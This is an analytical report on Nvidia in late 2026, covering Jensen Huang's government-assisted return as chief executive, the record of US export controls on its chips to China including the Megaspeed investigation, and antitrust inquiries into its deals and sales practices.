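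Trump had already said publicly that he would like to see Huang "make a big apology and go back", as *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reported on 21 November. When Trump returned from a trip to China at the end of that week, he asked Vance to talk to Huang. According to Stanciuc's summary of a New York Times report, Vance then worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a national security threat and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Trump said he first checked with the attorney general and the intelligence chief because he didn't want to recommend someone prosecutors might then indict.

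On 23 November, Nvidia announced the board's reasons for Huang's return. It said the directors had voted unanimously after meetings that satisfied them about his "candor and ability to lead", and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident his return posed no security risk. A committee of independent directors would finish its investigation into the reported foreign intelligence effort against him. Nvidia also set up a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

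The announcement doesn't mention the share price, but Trump said in a television interview that day that its fall had made it "a lot easier to convince them". Directors who had refused Huang on 17 November had since watched the company lose some $900 billion in market value, and had also received an assurance that only the government could give. Both may have influenced them, but no outsider can tell which counted for more.

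Even by the board's account, the government had a large part in the decision. If directors need officials to confirm that an executive is no security risk, officials can also withhold that confirmation. Nvidia had more reason than most companies to listen, since the same administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad.

### Choosing a governor

The president also chooses the head of the Federal Reserve, so political influence alone doesn't distinguish Nvidia from a central bank. But the law sets the process. The president nominates a chair, senators question the nominee at a public hearing, and the Senate votes. The chair serves a four-year term, and the president may remove a member of the Fed's board only "for cause".

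Unlike a Federal Reserve chair, Huang has no fixed public term and faces no confirmation hearing where senators could ask which borrowers he would support in a slump, or how he would choose between a failing lab and Nvidia's shareholders. Only a handful of senior officials knew about Vance's talks, and Trump would not say who had spoken for him at the board meeting.

The president had less formal power over Nvidia than he has over the Fed. He couldn't appoint anyone at Nvidia, and the board could have refused him again. But the law gives him a say over the Fed's leadership mainly when he makes appointments. His influence over Nvidia isn't limited in this way, so he could use it again the next time he dislikes one of the board's decisions.

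Trump's explanation, quoted by the Associated Press, was that the country needs Huang's leadership for the success of both the company and "the American Economy". Officials usually talk this way about a systemically important firm. The statement is good evidence that the White House was willing to act for Nvidia, but weak evidence that the economy needed Huang, because Trump is close to him.

Kedrosky thinks the episode created a "Trump call", which he compares to the "Greenspan put" of the dot-com boom, the belief that Fed chair Alan Greenspan would cut interest rates if markets fell far enough. A put is a contract that limits its owner's loss by letting them sell at a fixed price. If investors now expect the president to step in when Nvidia's shares fall, they have less reason to be careful about what they pay for the shares or about making loans that Nvidia guarantees. A single intervention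 is weak evidence for such a belief, and this one cost the government no money, whereas rescuing the borrowers behind those loans would.

### Credit, judgement and chip deliveries

A chip shortage takes much longer to appear than a loss of confidence in a lender, which can happen in a morning. The systems Nvidia delivered in mid-November had been in production for months, so an eleven-day absence was too short to disturb them much. Vera Rubin systems were shipping to CoreWeave, Nebius and three large cloud providers by 17 November, according to secwatch.observer. Kress said that suppliers were fully behind the company and that TSMC had visited its offices that week. Nvidia also said its plans for future chips were "on track". These are the company's own assurances, but no customer or supplier reported an interrupted delivery.

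Kaiser didn't expect one either. He thought Nvidia would keep its hold on AI training for at least two or three years because its customers have built on CUDA. His only worry about the neoclouds was money. CoreWeave's fall is more informative for that reason, because its shares dropped on a day when it had no particular reason to fear for its chip supply.

Reuters' *Jensen Huang's Comeback to Nvidia Underscores His Outsized Grip on AI* (2026) treats Huang's return as a sign of his personal sway over Washington, markets and the AI industry. This sway is a weakness for the neoclouds because Huang decides on guarantees case by case, so a lender counting on the next one has to guess what he will do. During the eleven days he was away, lenders had to guess what someone else would do. Nvidia could make them less dependent on one person's decisions by publishing its criteria for guarantees.

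Nobody had to find out whether Nvidia would actually pay, because its largest promises to customers could not yet fall due.

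## The record of export controls: government power over Nvidia's sales

Since 2022 the US government has tightened, loosened and again tightened its rules on Nvidia's chip sales to China, and most of the changes made Nvidia redesign a chip, write off stock or give up sales. In the quarter to October 2026 Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China, about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia's Colette Kress said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of a Reuters story.

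### How the controls work

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on chips. BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of calculations it can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. Since October 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for China. Some weaker chips need one too, especially if their performance is high for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match a stronger one.

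The policy for reviewing licence applications matters as much as the threshold. Officials will almost always refuse an application under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" they may approve the sale and attach conditions. BIS can therefore make a practically banned chip saleable by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

Nvidia's most advanced chips mostly come from factories in Taiwan, where American law normally doesn't apply. American export controls reach them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software. TSMC relies on American equipment, so the rule limits what it can make for Chinese customers as well as what Nvidia can sell them. The latest rule, from November 2026, keeps this worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS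 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Controls are easier to apply when one company makes most of the sales, as Sastry and colleagues argued about the chip supply chain in general. In April 2025 the government cut off Nvidia's main product for China by sending the company a letter. If ten firms of similar size sold accelerators, officials would have to track the products and customers of all ten, and a buyer refused by one firm could try another. But with one dominant seller, officials rely heavily on what that seller knows about its customers. Each threshold also affects a lot of the seller's revenue, and its engineers are good enough to design a chip that falls just below the limit.

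### Redesigned chips, 2022 and 2023

The first controls, in October 2022, were meant to hold back Chinese AI in general, not just the Chinese army. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a ban on military buyers alone would achieve little, because under China's policy of "military-civil fusion" the best commercial AI is always available to the military.

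Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Slow links were supposed to make a chip much less useful for training large models. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the computing power of the A100 and H100 but slower links.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Sales to China |
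|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The slower links did little to limit AI training. BIS concluded that the replacement chips gave Chinese customers "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by the policy website The Republic of Agora (2025). The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that BIS put too much weight on link speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

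In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains. The new rules also covered less capable chips and a wider range of countries, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. Nvidia responded with another redesign, the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of restrictions began. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's calculating power but faster memory, so it was poor for training models but fairly good for running them.

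These two rounds of controls changed what China could buy more than how much Nvidia sold there. According to Nvidia's annual reports, its sales to China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% to 13% over the same period because sales elsewhere grew faster.

### A worldwide rule that never took hold

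In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended chip export licensing to most of the world. About 18 close allies would have had nearly free access to chips, while most other countries would have faced quotas, often around 50,000 H100s' worth over several years. China and other arms-embargoed countries would have stayed largely shut out. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

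Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The quotas would have limited the company's sales to governments and cloud companies in over a hundred countries, so it had far more to lose than in China alone. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

The quotas never took effect, so nobody can measure what they would have done. But the announcement left exporters unsure about older rules that the diffusion rule had repeated or amended. More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS had to explain in guidance that exporters still needed a licence to sell to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023. BIS did not formally withdraw most of the diffusion rule until November 2026.

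### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a 15% share

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip for that market and could not easily sell it anywhere else. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it had placed with suppliers, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes the licence requirement as a major bargaining chip in the tariff dispute between the two countries.

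In July, after Huang had met Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. In August Trump confirmed that the price was 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, and lawyers questioned whether a payment in return for an export licence counted as such a tax. The arrangement also weakened the security argument for the original ban, because a chip judged too dangerous to sell in April was no safer in August, when Nvidia agreed to pay. A defender could answer that the H20 was never very dangerous and that the government had traded it for something it wanted more, but that would mean Nvidia lost $4.5 billion because of a negotiating tactic.

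After the reversal, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, less than 0.1% of its revenue, largely because Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying them.

### The H200 and the 25% payment

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea in October 2025. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has nearly seven times the calculating power.

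The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for such chips. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, include the following:

- Nvidia may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States.
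- Production for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer has to check its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

A laboratory based in the United States also has to test the chips there, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that routing the chips through the United States let the government collect its 25% as a tariff, which was probably easier to defend than a charge on exports.

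Two of the conditions govern who gets scarce chips. Huang had said that Nvidia gives American labs the first chance to buy, and the government made a version of that preference compulsory for the H200. If Americans have bought a million H200s, China can buy at most 500,000, and the limit will hardly rise once American buyers have switched to Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

In mid-July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that deliveries had begun but were very limited, Caixin reports. The $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter to October was therefore a sharp increase. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips. If the 25% applied to all of these sales, the government received $600 million.

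Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China, and Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The licences were still available, so the government had not banned the sales as it did in April 2025. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia most likely decided that 2% of its revenue wasn't worth the trouble while it faced a federal investigation of a former customer, hearings in Congress and a scandal about its chief executive. But weak Chinese demand or private pressure from officials could also explain the halt.

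### The rules in force in December 2026

In November the government turned to companies that use American chips without owning them. A Chinese lab could rent Nvidia chips in a data centre outside China, and BIS had not treated cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The act would give BIS clear power over remote use, but it still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

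A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at a combined score of 12 million. An H100 scores 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or only four or five of the 72-GPU Blackwell racks. A company that trains large models would easily exceed the threshold.

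The rule still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre buys them for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for that change of use. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

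BIS also extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that chips would go from there to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt. A local cloud company in Malaysia therefore needs a licence for chips that an American hyperscaler can install there without one. Nvidia has spent years and a great deal of money building up cloud companies other than the hyperscalers, but the exemption now gives the hyperscalers an advantage in these five countries.

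SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled in the little more than two weeks since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). This is evidence of how much business the rule disrupted, though delayed contracts may still go ahead with a licence.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies normally write their own rules, so this suggests that other parts of the government had taken control of the matter from the Commerce Department while critics were accusing it of being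 too soft on Nvidia.

### China's side

Beijing has also limited Nvidia's sales. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales in China, the country's internet regulator summoned the company and asked whether the chip contained "backdoors", hidden ways for outsiders to track or control it. Nvidia said it had none. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a different chip Nvidia had made for China. When the United States allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers were turning the chip away.

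Chinese officials had an obvious commercial motive, since a Chinese company that can't get Nvidia's chips has to consider Huawei's. They may also have been sincerely worried about security, because American lawmakers were then proposing chips that report their location. The US government had also cut off a product in April and could do so again, a risk that any buyer building its business on the H20 had to consider.

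Huawei has taken advantage of Nvidia's decline in China. In September 2025 it published a plan for three more generations of its Ascend accelerators by 2028, and Bloomberg reported that Huawei intended to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei's share of the world's computing power is still small, but most of its customers are in China, the one large market Nvidia has nearly lost. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero.

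In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang still argued that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", but in May he said that Nvidia had largely done so. The later $2.4 billion of sales there shows that he was slightly too pessimistic, or that some Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's chips when both governments allowed it.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The most reliable account of its case is the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), issued on 17 November, although both departments also defend their own conduct in it.

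The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export-control violations. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

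The claim that the company broke export law is still only an allegation. No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Singapore's police began investigating suspected false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. They found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed any offence, but concluded that she had knowingly understated her role in the company. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

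Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) summarises both governments' accounts and notes that neither has confirmed that a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. Megaspeed says that it takes its obligations "extremely seriously", has cooperated with the American authorities and has hired a law firm to make an inventory of its GPUs. The inventory could answer many of the investigators' questions if they can verify it.

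Evertiq also cites earlier reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The joint statement doesn't give a total or say how much Megaspeed bought before June 2025. Sales made before Nvidia had reason to be suspicious would raise questions about its checks, while later sales through other companies would raise questions about whether its "no sell" list worked.

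The main dispute is over why the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes reports that the department paused because the Justice Department asked it to. Both could be true, and prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand aside during a criminal investigation. The joint statement says it corrects inaccurate reports, but it doesn't identify them or mention the lawyer.

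Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and ABC News reports that lawmakers found differences between his testimony and that of Nvidia's general counsel. The differences alone don't show that either was lying, since people can give honest but conflicting accounts of events eighteen months earlier.

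The government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 24 November 2026), so American companies now need a licence to sell it technology. Nvidia had refused to sell to it 17 months earlier. During those months, the strongest known restriction on Megaspeed's chip supply was a private company's list. Nvidia can act on such a list quickly because it doesn't need the evidence a prosecutor would. But a customer listed by mistake has no court to appeal to, and Nvidia may leave off a customer that belongs on the list because it spends billions.

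### A lead in computing power or a gift to Huawei

Supporters of the controls argue that American labs' lead depends on having more and better chips. In comments published after the October 2023 rules, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called an edge in advanced chips "absolutely essential" for American leadership in AI (CNAS, 2023). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise argues against H200 sales because they give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have and the conditions on the sales are hard to enforce.

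Opponents think a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could never have won otherwise. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026), an article for investors, says the beneficiaries are Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon, and that the first thing Nvidia loses could be its strongest advantage, developers' use of CUDA. Developers who leave CUDA for Huawei's software may also take their experience with it to customers outside China.

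Both sides could be right, depending on whether Huawei can meet demand on its own. Suppose Nvidia would sell 50 units of computing power in China if the government let it. If buyers want 90 units and Huawei can make only 40, a ban leaves China with less than half the computing power it wants and does nothing for Huawei's sales. If buyers want 70 units and Huawei can make all 70, a ban leaves China just as well supplied and raises Huawei's sales from 20 units to 70.

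| | Huawei short of chips | Huawei short of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia allowed | 50 Nvidia + 40 Huawei = 90 | 50 Nvidia + 20 Huawei = 70 |
| Nvidia barred | 40 Huawei | 70 Huawei |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly points to a shortage of chips in China. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese companies reportedly wanted $70 billion of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500s, which seems to be the order Castellano's title refers to. They also reportedly rented enough capacity abroad for a single rule to disrupt billions of dollars of business. Companies with plenty of good domestic chips wouldn't need to do either. A Caixin headline from 17 November also describes Chinese labs as constrained by a lack of computing power.

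But Chinese officials have discouraged purchases from Nvidia, which would gain them little if Huawei sold everything it could make regardless. They seem to think that guaranteed demand helps Huawei improve its chips and software and persuade its suppliers to build factories, even if Chinese labs have to wait. Huawei's progress also depends on separate American controls on chipmaking machines. CSIS points out that a Chinese factory still made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, well beyond the 14 or 16 nanometres at which the controls were supposed to stop it.

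Smuggling weakens the case for controls as well. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. In Epoch AI's January count, chips equivalent to 15 million H100s needed just over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, the chips in China would be equivalent to around 2 million H100s. The true number is probably lower because older chips need more power for the same work, but even around 500,000 would be several times the 80,000 or so that Nvidia sold under licence in its best recent quarter. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, but those cases don't show how much smuggling escapes enforcement.

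Even leaky export controls raise costs and cause delays, and their designers wanted delay. Rhodium Group's *All In* calls the 2023 rules a bet that time and innovation are on America's side while China speeds up its search for substitutes. China's AI industry has still stayed competitive, according to The Republic of Agora. No one can know whether it would have caught up without controls, but its labs would probably have been better off with several times as many chips.

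Under export controls, Nvidia has so far lost a market but not profit. Its revenue doubled in the year when its Chinese sales nearly disappeared, because other customers bought all the chips it could make. If chips became plentiful, losing China would hurt Nvidia much more. It would have fewer places to sell its surplus, and might have to compete with Huawei in countries where American quotas or licences had made buyers nervous.

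### Chips that report where they are

Officials usually lose track of a chip after its first sale. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require restricted chips to include a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if a chip turned up somewhere it wasn't supposed to be.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The test could show that a chip is still somewhere near the country where it's registered, but it can't find an exact address. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip has moved, since a poor connection can also cause the delay.

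Nvidia objected, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that chips should have no backdoors, "kill switches" or spyware. He argued that hackers would also target any hidden control the American government could use, and that one flaw could affect hospitals, banks and power grids that run on the same hardware. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious weaknesses.

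This is a good argument against a remote off switch, but a weaker one against location checks, which need not give anyone control over what the chip does. Nvidia also worries that foreign buyers may avoid chips they suspect of sending information to Washington. That worry applies to both measures, and the Chinese regulator's summons in July 2025 showed that it was realistic. A rule for all American chips would at least not favour one American seller over another, but Huawei could advertise its chips as not subject to it.

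Nvidia has since moved some way towards its critics. In December 2025 it described software that customers could choose to install to estimate where their chips are. On 30 November 2026, just before Huang's hearings, it announced that neoclouds would have to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of the people using its advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). It also promised to apply the Commerce Department's licensing rule to data centres worldwide that serve restricted countries. The Chip Security Act is about the chips themselves, but this tool checks their users, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal that a chip had moved. Still, Nvidia can evidently impose checks on its customers when it wants to, so its earlier objection seems partly to have been to someone else imposing them.

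### Lobbyist and licence holder

Reuters reported that Huang lobbied for months before the government eased the H200 policy. Companies often lobby over rules that cost them billions, and Huang may well believe that sales to China are good for America. But Nvidia earns more when the rules are looser, regardless of the effect on security. A central bank also argues for the laws it prefers, and sometimes for more power, but its governors don't earn more when a foreign borrower gets access to its money.

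The payments gave the government a similar conflict of interest. Officials who decide whether a chip is safe to sell also know that each $1 billion of H200 sales brings the government $250 million. The sum is trivial in a federal budget of about $7 trillion, so it probably didn't decide the policy. But the payments make it harder to trust that a licence reflects only a judgement about security.

Nvidia's influence has also proved unreliable. It regained permission to sell the H20 after three months, but by then Chinese officials had turned against the chip. It also won approval for the H200, but gave up the sales within a year. Between those successes, it had no defence against a letter that took effect immediately. The November 2026 rule also took effect on the day it was published, with public comments accepted afterwards until 19 January.

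A central bank has more say over its foreign lending than Nvidia has over its foreign sales. In 2008 the Federal Reserve, in consultation with the Treasury, decided which foreign central banks could borrow dollars from it, and those it left out had to find dollars elsewhere. The nearest equivalent for AI chips is the list of countries and companies that need an American licence. Nvidia can argue about who belongs on that list and can refuse customers who aren't on it, but the Commerce Department keeps the list. By late 2026 the Treasury and the National Security Council were writing its rules.

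## The legal record: competition law and financial supervision

No court or competition authority has made a final ruling that Nvidia broke competition law. The closest is a preliminary finding in China, which concerns the conditions on a 2020 takeover. American financial regulators can't supervise Nvidia as they would a large bank, because a non-bank qualifies only if finance makes up at least 85% of its revenue or assets, and Nvidia is far below that.

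### What competition law forbids

Holding a monopoly is lawful in the United States, but the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market. In *Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court defined this as deliberately gaining or keeping monopoly power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. If Nvidia leads because it made good chips and wrote CUDA before competitors had anything similar, it can lawfully charge four times its costs. European law forbids the "abuse" of a dominant position, which can include charging unfairly high prices. Authorities rarely bring cases over such prices, partly because a fair price is hard to determine.

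Four practices are more likely to get a dominant chip seller into trouble.

- **Tying** means making a customer who wants one product buy another as well. Nvidia sells racks that combine chips and network links, so a regulator would ask whether a customer who wants only the chips can get them on reasonable terms.
- **Exclusive terms** stop a customer from using rivals' products. They are often lawful if rivals can still reach enough other customers.
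- **Penalising buyers of rival chips** could mean charging them more or delivering late, as two former rivals of Nvidia have alleged.
- **Investments that steer purchases** give a customer money or credit on the understanding that it will buy the investor's chips. American merger law covers purchases of part of a company's shares as well as whole takeovers.

A small discount can shut out a rival if customers get it only by buying exclusively from one supplier. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 accelerators, and 70 of them have to be Nvidia's because its customers' code needs CUDA. Nvidia charges $30,000 per chip but takes 10% off the whole order if the company buys all 100, for a total of $2.7 million. If the company buys only 70, it pays $2.1 million. That leaves $600,000 for the other 30, so a rival has to sell them for $20,000 each, a third less than Nvidia's normal price, to match the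 offer. A guarantee or an investment that depends on exclusivity could work the same way.

Such cases are hard to prove. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly over rebates for computer makers that bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. A lower EU court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient competitor. The EU's highest court upheld that judgment in 2024.

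### Where each case stands

| Case | Main question | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm takeover, 2020–2022 | Would Nvidia withhold Arm's designs from rivals? | Nvidia gave up the deal, so no court ruled |
| Run:ai takeover, 2024 | Would Nvidia make Run:ai's software work badly with rival chips? | European Commission approved it |
| US conduct inquiry | Has Nvidia used its deals, stakes or sales terms against rivals? | Open, no finding |
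| US inquiry into the Groq deal | Did Nvidia design the deal to avoid a merger review? | Open, no finding |
| US questions about Hugging Face | Could Nvidia use the platform to hurt rivals? | Open, and Nvidia has not completed the purchase |
| French inquiry | Has Nvidia used anti-competitive practices? | Reported near its end in July, no finding |
| Chinese case over Mellanox | Did Nvidia break the conditions of a takeover? | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, no reported penalty |

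Regulators have had most success with Nvidia when they could act before a deal closed. In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry, including Nvidia's competitors. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's technology and the confidential plans of Arm's licensees against those licensees. British and European authorities had also opened in-depth reviews. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022 and wrote off about $1.36 billion it had paid in advance. Merger law let the authorities act on a prediction of harm, without proving that Nvidia had done anything wrong.

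Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq did not go through that process. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026), Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, but did not buy the company. The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon afterwards and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

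The word "non-exclusive" matters because it affects whether the deal had to be reported. In 2026 companies generally have to report takeovers worth more than about $134 million and wait for the government to review them. Buying an exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, but buying a non-exclusive one usually doesn't, because the owner can still license the technology to others. However, the reporting rules require officials to ignore a structure that the parties chose to avoid filing, and to look at what the deal really does. Nvidia's motive is therefore part of the case, and its internal documents would be the best evidence of it.

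Nvidia says the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers. The Next Web points out that this defends the outcome without explaining the deal's structure. Nvidia's accounts contain one hint that it acquired a business. A company normally records goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of identifiable assets, only when it makes such an acquisition. Nvidia's goodwill rose from about $6 billion to $20.8 billion in the three months to January 2026, and much of the increase probably came from the Groq deal. Accounting rules and merger law define an acquisition differently, so this doesn't settle the legal question.

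Even if the government won, the result might be modest. Fines for failing to report a deal are about $53,000 a day, or $19 million for a year, which is 0.1% of the reported $20 billion price of the Groq deal. Investigators doubt they could force Nvidia to unwind the deal.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, for $12.9 billion. This is an ordinary takeover, so officials can try to block it. They want to know whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to The Next Web's *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

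**Sales practices.** A broader American inquiry, which began under President Biden, covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured buyers. According to Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026), the news site Semafor reported in November 2026 on Justice Department inquiries involving Nvidia and two other technology companies, with no sign so far of criminal charges.

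The most relevant new evidence about pressure on buyers comes from Nvidia's guarantee programme for neoclouds. Quasim (2026), in *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns*, summarises reports that Nvidia told some neoclouds they could rent chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia preferred them to spread capacity among several small AI firms. Some neoclouds objected that they should choose their own customers. Nvidia's employees worried about how much control the company would have and about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia paused some of the deals in August, less than two months after introducing the programme, but says the programme is still in place and "continues to evolve".

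Spreading chips among small firms could increase competition between AI developers. But if a neocloud needs Nvidia's approval for each tenant, Nvidia could keep out a developer that uses Google's chips. The reports don't show that Nvidia did this, but if they are accurate, the terms went further than a normal lender's interest in whether tenants can pay. The reports also suggest that competition law can change a company's behaviour without anyone winning a case.

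In September 2023, French officials raided a company "in the graphics cards sector", understood to be Nvidia, according to Silicon UK's *France Prepares Formal Nvidia Antitrust Charges*. The French competition authority's 2024 report on AI listed abuse by chip suppliers as its first competition risk and discussed CUDA, according to Heise's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*.

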